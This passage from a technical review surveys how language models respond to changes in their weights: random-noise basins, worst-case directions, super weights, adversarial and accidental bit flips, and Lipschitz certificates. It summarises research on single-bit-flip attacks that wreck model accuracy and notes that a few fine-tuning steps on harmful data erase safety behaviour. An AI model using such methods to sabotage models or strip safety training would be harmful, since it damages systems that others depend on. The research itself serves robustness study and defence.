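The σ values in this test don't fit the rest of the paper. Elsewhere, Qwen2.5-7B wrote no correct programs at σ = 0.006, and its safety score stayed constant only up to 0.001, yet in this test most directions left that score unchanged at 0.01. A related calculation uses σ = 0.003 in the main text and σ = 0.03 in the appendix. Both discrepancies would disappear if the σ values in the appendix were ten times too large, so the 90% figure probably applies at about 0.001.

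### Right-or-wrong scores and likelihoods

The basin appears only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues scored the same Qwen model by likelihood, the curve was smooth, with no flat floor or sharp edge. They use this to explain why an earlier study that measured likelihood found a gradual decline instead of a basin.

Margins explain much of the difference. Suppose the right answer leads by a logit margin of 4, and the noise shifts that margin by a random amount with standard deviation s. The answer flips about 3 times in 100,000 when s is 1, 2% of the time when s is 2, and 16% when s is 4. The probabilities, in contrast, change with any amount of noise.

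Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is more than this threshold effect, because the noisy models often gave correct answers in different words. For example, when asked for help hacking a government database, the original model refused on the grounds that it would be illegal and unethical, and the noisy copies refused in several other ways. Tokens can therefore change inside the basin. But this example is weak evidence that the basin is more than a threshold effect, since a great many different sentences count as a refusal.

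As with compressed models, accuracy on mathematics may stay at 84% because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Any new failure on safety would lower the score from 100%, since there are no wrong answers that could become right.

### Longer training and greater sensitivity

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added Gaussian noise scaled to the starting weights. Noise of the same size raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer, an effect they call progressive sensitivity.

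Longer training improves the model without noise, but it also increases the damage that noise does. In a hypothetical example, training lowers perplexity from 30 to 25 and then to 24, while the increase caused by noise grows from 2 to 4 and then to 8. The noisy model's perplexity therefore falls from 32 to 29 and then rises back to 32. Springer and colleagues found U-shaped curves of this kind, and perplexity started rising earlier in training when the noise was larger.

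Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset, also changes the weights and produced a similar pattern. After instruction tuning, OLMo-1B trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on standard benchmarks than a version trained on only 2.3 trillion. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such loss up to 3 trillion tokens.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Progressive sensitivity compares models trained for different lengths of time, so it doesn't rule out a basin in a finished model's scores. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 or so usually recommended to make the best use of computing power, and its close successor Llama-3.1-8B still has a basin.

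But Chen and colleagues also report that basins widen during training, and suggest that training past the point of diminishing returns might make models more robust. That does clash with Springer and colleagues' trend. The experiments differ in several ways:

| Study | Noise | Score | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | absolute | right-or-wrong answers | wider basin |
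| Springer and colleagues | scaled to starting weights | perplexity | more damage |
| Urdshals and colleagues | relative | loss | mostly less tolerance |
| Urdshals and colleagues | absolute | loss | mixed |

(Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token.)

The choice of score could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose longer training doubles the logit shift from a given amount of noise, from 1 to 2, but also raises the margin on a typical benchmark question from 2 to 6. The chance that noise flips the answer then falls from 2.3% to 0.13%. On web text, many next words stay uncertain however long training lasts, so margins can't grow as much, and doubling the shift roughly quadruples the KL divergence. The same model would then have a wider basin when scored on benchmarks, but its perplexity on web text would be more sensitive to noise.

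The results also depend on how the noise is scaled. Urdshals and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters at different stages of training. They defined the critical σ as the noise level that raises the loss by 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.65. The critical σ mostly fell during training when the noise was relative to the size of the weights. The trend was "more complicated" for absolute noise, probably because the weights change size during training.

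A model's tolerance to noise can fall in relative terms while rising in absolute terms. Suppose a model first tolerates 10% relative noise with typical weights of 0.02, and later tolerates only 8% with typical weights of 0.03. Its absolute tolerance has risen from 0.002 to 0.0024. Growing weights could therefore make basins look wider under absolute noise. They can't explain Springer and colleagues' result, because noise scaled to the starting weights also stays fixed as the weights grow, and it still did more damage.

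Urdshals and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect the fall in tolerance. They estimated each model's local learning coefficient, λ. For small ε, the volume of nearby weight settings that raise the loss by at most ε is proportional to ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor. A larger λ therefore means a smaller volume around the trained weights, and λ generally rose during training. Their largest models had 6.9 billion parameters, about the same as those in the basin study, so model size alone is unlikely to explain the conflict.

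Another candidate is the learning rate, the size of the training steps, which developers usually reduce towards the end of training. Training tends to raise the sharpness of the loss (its largest curvature) to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a lower η allows greater sharpness. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports rising sharpness in five language models whose intermediate versions are public. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) finds that damage from rounding the weights jumps when the learning rate falls, regardless of how much data the model has been trained on.

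Springer and colleagues partly controlled for this by reducing the learning rate to zero in every run. However, their longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of the amount of data and the schedule remain hard to separate. There is good evidence that sensitivity grows when it is measured by likelihood. It is unclear whether the same is true for right-or-wrong scores, and finding out would require measuring both on the same checkpoints with the same noise.

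### When noise improves the score

Noise sometimes makes a model better at a task. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, perturbed Qwen2.5 chat models 500 times each with absolute noise of σ = 0.001 and measured the share of noisy copies that did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, this share rose from 0% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 64% for the 32-billion-parameter model. It rose from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

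The 0% fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the smallest Qwen model has no basin. If noise changed some answers at random without making the model better or worse on average, about half of the copies would still match or beat the original, so the 64% is less surprising than it looks. The share of copies that gained at least five points also rose with model size, which is stronger evidence for improvement.

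Gan and Isola describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, which are copies of the model with random noise added to the weights. Copies that did well on one task often did badly on others, and this specialisation increased with model size. Noise that doesn't change a model's score on one benchmark may therefore still have changed its other abilities.

Their method for using these copies, RandOpt, has three steps:

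1. Make up to 5,000 noisy copies of the model, with σ between 0.001 and 0.003.
2. Score each copy on 200 training questions and keep the best 50.
3. Answer each new question by majority vote among the 50.

This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1% and matched or beat standard training methods in most comparisons that used the same amount of training computation. Part of the gain came from formatting. In a separate breakdown for the same model, 19.0% of the test questions became correct only because the answer now appeared in the required format, and 12.3% because the model now solved a problem it had previously got wrong.

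Choosing the best of many copies on a small set of questions also favours copies that did well by luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the search on GSM8K with 18 models, keeping the best 20 of 300 copies of each. For 12 of the models, some selected copies still beat the original on new questions, but on average only 20% of the selected copies did.

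### The same gain without touching the weights

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the large gains and tested how much of the noise was necessary. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% without noise and 90.8% with noise in all its weights. Noise in a single component of the first layer produced at least 85% of that improvement.

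They then added noise to the logits instead of the weights. Each copy got one random number per token in the vocabulary, which the software added to that token's logit at every step and for every question. A copy might be slightly more likely to write "so" and slightly less likely to write "therefore" throughout. Selection and voting worked as before. The table compares this method with others on the same model.

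| Task | Unaltered | Weight noise, selection, vote | Logit bias, selection, vote | Vote only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

"Vote only" takes the majority answer among 50 random samples from the unaltered model, with no selection. This accounts for most of the gain. Selection mattered more with weaker models, because their unfiltered samples were often wrong. The logit-bias version chose from 1,000 copies and the weight-noise version from 5,000. When both chose from 5,000, Dufour and colleagues found no significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Logit bias did better in three combinations, all on reasoning tasks, and worse in three, all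 on other tasks.

They also checked how well a first-order calculation describes weight noise. Using the model's gradients, they predicted the logits under noise and counted how many of the actual changes in the top token the prediction reproduced:

| σ | 0.00025 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token changes reproduced | 97.5% | 89.7% | 75.9% | 47.2% | 25.3% |

Weight noise at σ = 0.001 acts mostly as a random shift in the logits. The prediction fails over roughly the same range where Qwen2.5-7B's programming score collapsed, although that is a different model. Gradient-based scores such as the Fisher matrix should therefore work much better inside a basin than near its edge.

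The reply weakens the case for specialists hidden in the weights but doesn't rule them out, because its language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, and Gan and Isola found the highest share of successful copies at 32 billion. Both papers indicate that noise small enough to leave the average score intact still changes which questions the model gets right, since voting among noisy copies helps only when they make different mistakes.

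### Training with noise

If random noise harms a model, developers can add it during training so that the model learns to cope. Chen and colleagues minimised the average loss over noisy weights:

L(θ) = −E[log p(x | θ + ε)], with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

At each training step, the software adds fresh random noise to the weights, calculates the gradient at the noisy weights and applies the update to the original ones. One experiment used this method with a noise level of σ = 0.01 to train a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters on web text.

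After 300,000 steps, the noise-trained model had a slightly higher loss than one trained normally (2.97 against 2.94). Both were then fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, which raised their loss on the original kind of text to 3.37 for the noise-trained model and 3.49 for the normal one. The noise-trained model's loss therefore rose by about a quarter less, and it learned the new material almost as fast. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell by 4.6 points, compared with 5.6 for the normal model.

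A shorter comparison, of 40,000 steps, included two other methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains against approximately the worst nearby setting of the weights instead of a random one, and takes about twice as much computation per step. Continuous dropout adds noise to the activations. The table gives the loss on the original kind of text with random noise in the weights, and the loss on the same kind of text after fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text. Fine-tuning distance is the root-mean-square change per weight, so it is directly comparable with σ.

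| Training | No change | Noise, σ = 0.01 | Noise, σ = 0.02 | Noise, σ = 0.035 | Fine-tuning, 0.0001 | Fine-tuning, 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.05 | 3.13 | 3.68 | 7.41 | 4.90 | 7.13 |
| SAM (strong setting) | 3.08 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 5.01 | 3.26 | 4.47 |
| Dropout (strong setting) | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.72 | 4.23 | 6.64 |
| Weight noise | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 3.52 | 3.37 | 4.55 |

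Training with noise clearly widened the region of low loss. Oddly, at σ = 0.01, the level used in training, the noise-trained model had the same loss as the normal model. It had lower loss only under larger noise.

Chen and colleagues' results only loosely support their conclusion that resistance to random noise translates directly into resistance to fine-tuning. Noise at σ = 0.02 raised the loss by 0.07 for the dropout model and 0.08 for the noise-trained model, while the shorter fine-tuning run raised it by 1.00 and 0.26, respectively. The SAM model had a lower loss than the noise-trained model after both fine-tuning runs in the table, even though it was more sensitive to noise at σ = 0.02. The noise-trained model did better only at longer fine-tuning distances.

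Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, provide more evidence for SAM. In models with 20 to 150 million parameters, SAM, larger learning rates and a shorter learning-rate decay at the end of training all reduced forgetting after further training, by up to 80%. A short SAM stage applied to OLMo-2-1B cut the damage from 4-bit rounding by 40%.

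Chen and colleagues also propose that ordinary fine-tuning harms a model no more than random noise does, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. The results in the table contradict this for weight changes of equal size. Noise with σ = 0.01 raised the normal model's loss by 0.08, while fine-tuning that moved the weights only a hundredth as far raised it by 1.85.

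## Chosen changes to the weights

Adding random noise to the weights shows what a typical change does. The most damaging change of the same size can be far worse, but researchers have to search for it. Some move every weight slightly, while others look for a single weight, or one bit of a weight, that the whole model depends on.

### The steepest direction

Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in the loss L that any change ε to the weights θ can cause within a radius ρ:

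S(ρ) = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of [L(θ + ε) − L(θ)]

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. The usual shortcut takes one step of length ρ along the gradient g, the steepest direction at the starting point:

ε* = ρg / ‖g‖,  S(ρ) ≈ ρ‖g‖

The training method SAM, which Foret, Kleiner and Neyshabur introduced in *Sharpness-aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2021), normally uses this shortcut. Liu and colleagues prove that its error is at most βρ²/2, where β limits how fast the gradient can change and ρ is the radius. With a gradient of norm 0.5, a β of 10 and a radius of 0.1, the estimated rise is 0.05 and could be off by as much as 0.05, so the true rise could be between 0 and 0.1.

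The shortcut works worst near a minimum of the loss, where training tends to end. The gradient there is close to zero, so curvature determines how much the loss rises. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) derives that the worst rise exactly at a minimum is about ½ρ²λ, where λ is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is 50a² + ½b². At a = 0 and b = 0.1, the gradient points along b. A step of 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by 0.015, but a step of the same size along a raises it by 0.5.

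Taking several steps and recalculating the gradient each time can help find the most damaging nearby weights. Chen and Zhou (2026) found in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that, in an image classifier, the gradient after the first step pointed closer to the worst nearby setting than the original gradient did, though often still inaccurately. The damage a search finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, however long the search runs.

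Sharpness also depends on how the weights are scaled. In the earlier example, a model with weights u = 2 and v = 1 made the same predictions as one with u = 0.2 and v = 10. Within a radius of 0.1, u can shrink by 5% in the first version and by 50% in the second. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) describes a common correction, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size.

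### Random and worst directions at the same length

After finding basins under random noise, Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction and moved the weights along it by the same distances as in the noise test. Llama, Qwen and Mistral each lost all four tested abilities at the smallest step. If the steps were spaced as in the noise test, the smallest was equivalent to σ = 0.0005, a Euclidean norm of about 42 in a model with 7 billion weights. Random noise with twice that norm had left Qwen2.5-7B's scores almost unchanged.

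Every curve reached its maximum loss by the first point, so the test gives only an upper limit on the distance to the edge. The paper is also inconsistent about the length of the direction, which equals the length of the noise in the equation but is rescaled to one in the description of the search. If the description is right, the steps were about 84,000 times shorter than the noise.

The loss can change sharply when the weights move in one direction and barely change in most others, because the weights have so many dimensions. In a model with d weights, a random step typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction. For 7 billion weights, that is about 1/84,000. To first order, a step along the gradient therefore changes the loss as much as a typical random step about 84,000 times as long.

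Curvature has a similar effect. The average rise in loss from random steps depends on the average curvature, and the worst rise depends on the largest curvature. If one direction in a thousand has a curvature of 100 and the others have a curvature of 1, a step of 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 at worst and by 0.0055 on average.

Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took the change that fine-tuning had made to Qwen2.5-7B and scaled it to the same lengths as the noise. Moving towards the developers' long-context version had effects similar to moving in a random direction. The flat region was narrower in the direction produced by training on Alpaca. In the direction produced by ten training steps on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge remained intact, so a direction can be close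 to the worst for one ability and nearly harmless for the rest.

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) found that SAM, which trains against the worst direction of weight change, protected models better than training with random noise when the random noise in the test was small, but did poorly when it was large. The GPT-2 models in the previous section followed the same pattern.

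### Super weights

Changing very few weights can also damage a model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one weight in Llama-7B whose removal makes the model write gibberish. They call it a super weight.

| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |
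| Super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Super weight set to zero, its main activation restored | 721 | 50.1% |

The 7,000 other weights included some larger than the super weight, so its importance doesn't come from size alone. It sits in an early layer and multiplies an input that is already unusually large. The product is a huge activation that later layers carry forward at the same position and with the same value, regardless of the prompt. Restoring that activation recovered about 43% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways.

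Without the super weight, the model tends to predict common filler words. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. By contrast, making super weights somewhat larger slightly improved accuracy.

Yu and colleagues listed between one and six super weights for each model they examined. Instruction-tuned versions of two models had them in the same places as the originals. The positions also hardly depend on the input text. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) ran 1,000 encyclopedia passages through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes for every passage.

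### The replication in ten models

Subramanian and colleagues also repeated the deletion test, zeroing the published super weights in five models and the two largest weights in five others.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 published | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 published | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 published | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
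| Mistral-7B | 1 published | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 published | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 largest | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 largest | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 largest | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 largest | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 largest | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

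They conclude that the collapse "does not universally apply to all LLMs". The table doesn't establish this, because the two groups differ in how the weights were chosen as well as in the models. Yu and colleagues had located super weights by their activation spikes and found that deleting thousands of other large weights has little effect. The five unaffected models may have super weights that a ranking by size misses. OLMo-7B may have lost less accuracy for a similar reason, since Yu and colleagues list four super weights for it and the replication removed two.

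Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks called experts, provide better evidence that some models lack super weights. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for activation spikes in four of these models and zeroed the weights that seemed responsible. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text. Its three critical weights were in the same three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as essential. The other three models also had spikes, but zeroing the candidate weights had little effect. Their spikes may come from parts of the model that the method doesn't cover.

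Whole neurons can also be critical. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), switching off three neurons raised Gemma-7B's perplexity from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. Giving every token the same probability would produce a far lower perplexity, so the damaged model must have given high probability to wrong tokens.

Changes meant to improve a model can make it much worse if they affect the wrong few weights. Subramanian and colleagues trained 4,096 of OLMo-1B's largest weights and froze the rest. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, close to what guessing would give. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer instead raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this control only once.

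### What one bit can do

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and the damage from flipping one depends on its place in the row. The BF16 format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) give the value as

x = ±2^(e − 127) × (1 + fraction)

where e is the exponent field, a whole number from 0 to 255. The weight 0.01 is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, so its e is 120, or 01111000 in binary. Changing the first digit to 1 adds 128 to e and multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

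| Bit flipped in 0.01 | New value | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| First exponent bit | 3.4 × 10³⁶ | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |
| Second exponent bit | 5.4 × 10⁻²² | 0.01 |
| Last exponent bit | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| First fraction bit | 0.0139 | 0.0039 |

Each of these changes alters only one weight, the fewest possible. But flipping the first exponent bit produces a change whose Euclidean norm is more than 30 orders of magnitude larger than that of any noise in the previous section. That bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which should include nearly all weights, so flipping it almost always makes the weight enormous or invalid.

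Bit flips do less damage in other formats. FP16 has only five exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.01 into about 655. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) tested FP16 by introducing errors in intermediate calculations instead of stored weights. On yes-or-no questions, a Phi model scored 62.8% when the first exponent bit flipped and at least 80.5% for every other bit position. Eight-bit integers have no exponent, so the worst flip changes a weight by about the size of the largest weight that shares its scale.

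Flipping one bit can destroy a model's accuracy even when the altered weight stays within its layer's normal range. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) considered only such flips in *SBFA*. In seven BF16 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, one chosen flip reduced MMLU accuracy to 0%, from original scores of 53% to 77%. Guessing would score 25%, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving recognisable answers.

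The search found between 8 and 53 bits per model that could each push accuracy below chance. When limited to weights stored as 8-bit integers, it found two such bits in each of six models and none in Gemma3-12B. In Qwen3-1.7B, the count rose from 2 to 62 when the search could also change parameters left in 16 bits, such as those in normalisation layers. Most of the critical bits found in that model were therefore outside the large weight matrices that compression studies usually examine.

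The following comparison shows how little the size of a change reveals about its effect.

| Change | Weights altered | Euclidean norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, σ = 0.001, Qwen2.5-7B | all | about 84 | scores almost unchanged |
| Worst direction, smallest step, Qwen2.5-7B | all | about 42 | all four abilities lost |
| Two largest weights zeroed, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | up to 1.7 | no change |
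| Two super weights zeroed, OLMo-1B | 2 | up to 1.2 | perplexity 13 → 47,951 |

(The last two norms use the largest weight in each model, 1.20 and 0.83.)

### Random bit errors

Bits also flip by accident, because of faulty memory cells or radiation. Error-correcting codes correct most of these errors, but not all. According to Ko and colleagues, Meta attributed 72 interruptions to memory errors that the hardware couldn't correct during a 54-day training run of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips.

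Ko and colleagues simulated uncorrected errors in Llama-3.2-1B. When they flipped only first exponent bits, at an average of 0.15 flips per trial, the model's performance collapsed in 1 trial in 100. At an average of 1.5 flips, it fell to near chance in 10 in 100. Both results imply that about 7% of such flips cause a collapse. Errors in sign and fraction bits had no significant effect until the rate reached 10⁻⁵, or more than a million flips per trial.

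However, the 7% figure is weak evidence about weights, because the errors could also affect activations, and there were 156 billion activation values compared with about 1 billion weights. Of the trials with 0.15 flips on average, only about 1 in 1,000 would have included a flipped weight.

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) restricted the errors to weights. They stored the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, as 8-bit integers and flipped bits at random at a rate of 0.0003 per bit. Perplexity stayed near normal in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

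Each trial probably flipped about 200,000 bits, since the affected layers have some 85 million weights. Liu and Chen replayed parts of the error pattern to find what caused a collapse, and found single bit flips that could each cause one on their own. If every collapse came from one such bit, the 5.2% failure rate would imply about 180 critical bits among 680 million. A single random flip would then have about a 1 in 4 million chance of breaking the model.

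The critical bits traced in OPT belonged to weights that multiply the same outlying activation. That activation reached about 6, while its neighbours stayed between about −0.2 and 0.2, so the same error in a weight had about 30 times the effect. Super weights also multiply an unusually large activation, but OPT failed when a weight was corrupted, which doesn't show that deleting the weight would do the same damage.

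Liu and Chen's remedy spreads the large activation over many channels. For activations X, weights W and a rotation matrix Q,

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The layer computes the same result, apart from rounding, but no single weight multiplies the whole outlier. None of the tested models collapsed in 1,000 trials each, which puts the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Reading a prompt took 5–14% longer on four representative models.

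### Patterns across inputs

A damaged weight affects every prompt, so it can produce a pattern across answers. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They selected 64 bits with each of five methods, flipped them one at a time and tested the models on 1,140 MMLU questions.

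The damage depended on both the model and the method. With one method, 62 of the 64 flips cut Mistral's accuracy at least in half. The same method barely affected Gemma, but another found three bits that halved Gemma's accuracy. In Llama, 61 of the first method's 64 flips raised perplexity above 1,000, yet only one halved accuracy. Llama's accuracy was 47.1% before the flips, so halving it requires doing worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Mistral started at 64.1%, and half of that is still above 25%.

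Some changes in behavior also had little effect on accuracy. At least 14 of the flips from another method lowered Llama's accuracy by less than 10% of its original value, even though the model then gave the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions. The paper doesn't report how often the unaltered model chose "A", so part of the bias may have existed before the flips. In Mistral, by contrast, at least 31 flips halved accuracy without any one answer becoming dominant.

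These faults can survive further training. Wang and colleagues took the 64 bits that the first method selected in Llama and, without searching again, flipped the same positions in three image-and-text models built on it. Accuracy fell by at least half in all three.

### What an average over weight noise can reveal

Average performance under Gaussian noise is a good guide to the effect of small, independent errors spread over all the weights. It reveals little about rare critical weights because the noise hardly changes them. Noise with σ = 0.001 typically changes a weight of 0.83 by about 0.1%. Setting that weight to zero would take a draw 830 standard deviations from the mean, so repeating the test a million times would not help.

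A critical weight may be unusually sensitive to small changes yet barely affect the average rise in loss from small random noise. Near a minimum, that average is ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures for all the weights, where σ² is the variance of the noise added to each weight. In a model with 7 billion weights, a weight with a million times the average curvature adds only about 0.014% to that sum.

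Rotation can remove a critical bit without changing the result of a noise test. It preserves the Euclidean length of every change to the weights, and Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation. Before rounding, Liu and Chen's rotated layers would therefore have the same average score at every σ and the same worst-case sharpness as the original layers. Neither measure would show that flipping a single bit could break the original model.

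Random deletions and bit errors can reveal critical weights only in trials that happen to affect them. In the earlier test by Dai and colleagues, removing a random 5% of a model's weights did little harm, but one such draw has a 95% chance of missing any particular weight. Averaging over more draws includes the failures but can make them look mild. If 5.2% of trials each lost 40 points of accuracy and the rest lost none, the average loss would be 2.1 points. Reporting the worst result and the share of trials that collapse avoids this problem.

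## Bounds that hold for every perturbation

Searches like those in the previous section give only a lower limit on the worst case. A certified bound is a proven upper limit on how much any perturbation up to a given size can shift the output. Researchers often express it as a certified radius, a distance within which the top answer can't change.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a certificate proves stability rather than correctness. The certified radius can also be much shorter than the true distance to a change in the answer, which usually takes too long to compute. ReLU units pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. For networks built from them, deciding whether any perturbation of a given size changes the answer is NP-complete, so the running time of every known exact method can rise steeply as the network grows. Practical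 methods compute a shorter radius instead.

### Multiplying Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

If a function's Lipschitz constant L is 6, moving its input by 0.1 moves its output by at most 0.6. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, L is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. When layers run one after another, each can amplify the change passed on by the previous layer, so the network's constant is at most the product of the layers' constants.

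Dividing the margin by √2 × L gives a certified radius. The factor of √2 is needed because when the logit vector moves a distance D, the gap between the top logit and the runner-up shrinks most if the first falls and the second rises by D/√2 each, for a total of √2 × D. Suppose a network has two layers with constants 2 and 3, and its margin on some input is 1.7. L is at most 6, so no change to that input shorter than 1.7/(1.41 × 6) = 0.20 can alter the top answer.

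A bound on how much the logits change also bounds how much the probabilities change. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the distance between two softmax outputs is at most half the distance between their logits, in all commonly used norms. Total variation is therefore at most a quarter of the summed absolute changes in the logits. In the earlier four-token example, raising B's logit by 0.6 gives a bound of 0.15, and the actual total variation was 0.144.

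The product of the layers' constants can be far too large, because the layers may not all stretch the same direction the most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one number by 2 and another by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 3. The constants are again 2 and 3, with a product of 6. But the network multiplies the numbers by 0.2 and 0.3, so its true constant is 0.3. Using 6 instead makes the certified radius 20 times smaller.

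Developers can avoid a large product by building every layer with a constant of at most 1 and then training the network to produce large margins. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. Neither the margin nor the constant means much alone. For example, dividing all the logits by 100 divides both L and the margin by 100, so the smaller L doesn't make the network more robust.

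Certificates also depend on the software that computes them. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in the program behind the abstaining classifier by Leino and colleagues. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but adversarial examples within that distance existed for more digits than the program had left uncertified. Errors often come from the iterative method for estimating the largest singular value. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large.

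### Why attention has no finite constant

Language models rely on self-attention layers, which replace each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, after some matrix multiplications. The weights in this average come from a softmax over dot products between the vectors, so the input affects both the vectors being averaged and their weights.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A one-dimensional case shows why. Let three tokens have the values 0, s and −s, and let all the learned matrices equal 1. The first token's dot product with every token is 0, so each gets a weight of 1/3 and the output is their average, 0. If the first token moves up slightly, its dot product with s rises and its dot product with −s falls, which shifts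 weight from −s to s. The output then rises at a rate of

(1 + 2s²) / 3

This is 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10, and 6,667 when s is 100. The rate has no upper limit because s has none.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) gives less weight to the unbounded case because the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that if all token vectors lie within a fixed distance of zero, the constant grows at most in proportion to the square root of the text's length. Making the text four times as long would then at most double this bound on the constant.

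But a finite constant can still be very large, as with the value of 6,667, and the bound for a model with dozens of layers is the product of dozens of such constants. Layer normalisation, which most models use to keep their vectors at a standard scale, has a similar problem because its stretching factor grows without limit as the entries of a vector become equal.

Kim and colleagues proposed a version of attention that does have a finite Lipschitz constant. It bases the attention weights on the squared distance between transformed tokens instead of their dot product. Their bound on the constant still grows slightly faster than the square root of the text's length.

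### Transformers trained under a bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept the Lipschitz constants of language models under a chosen bound throughout training. They limited the largest singular value of each weight matrix after every training step, removed layer normalisation and scaled the attention dot products down further than usual. They also replaced the usual addition of each layer's update to the vector with a weighted average of the old vector and the update. Each plain addition can double distances even if the update has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so 40 additions could multiply distances by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

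The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters on web text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

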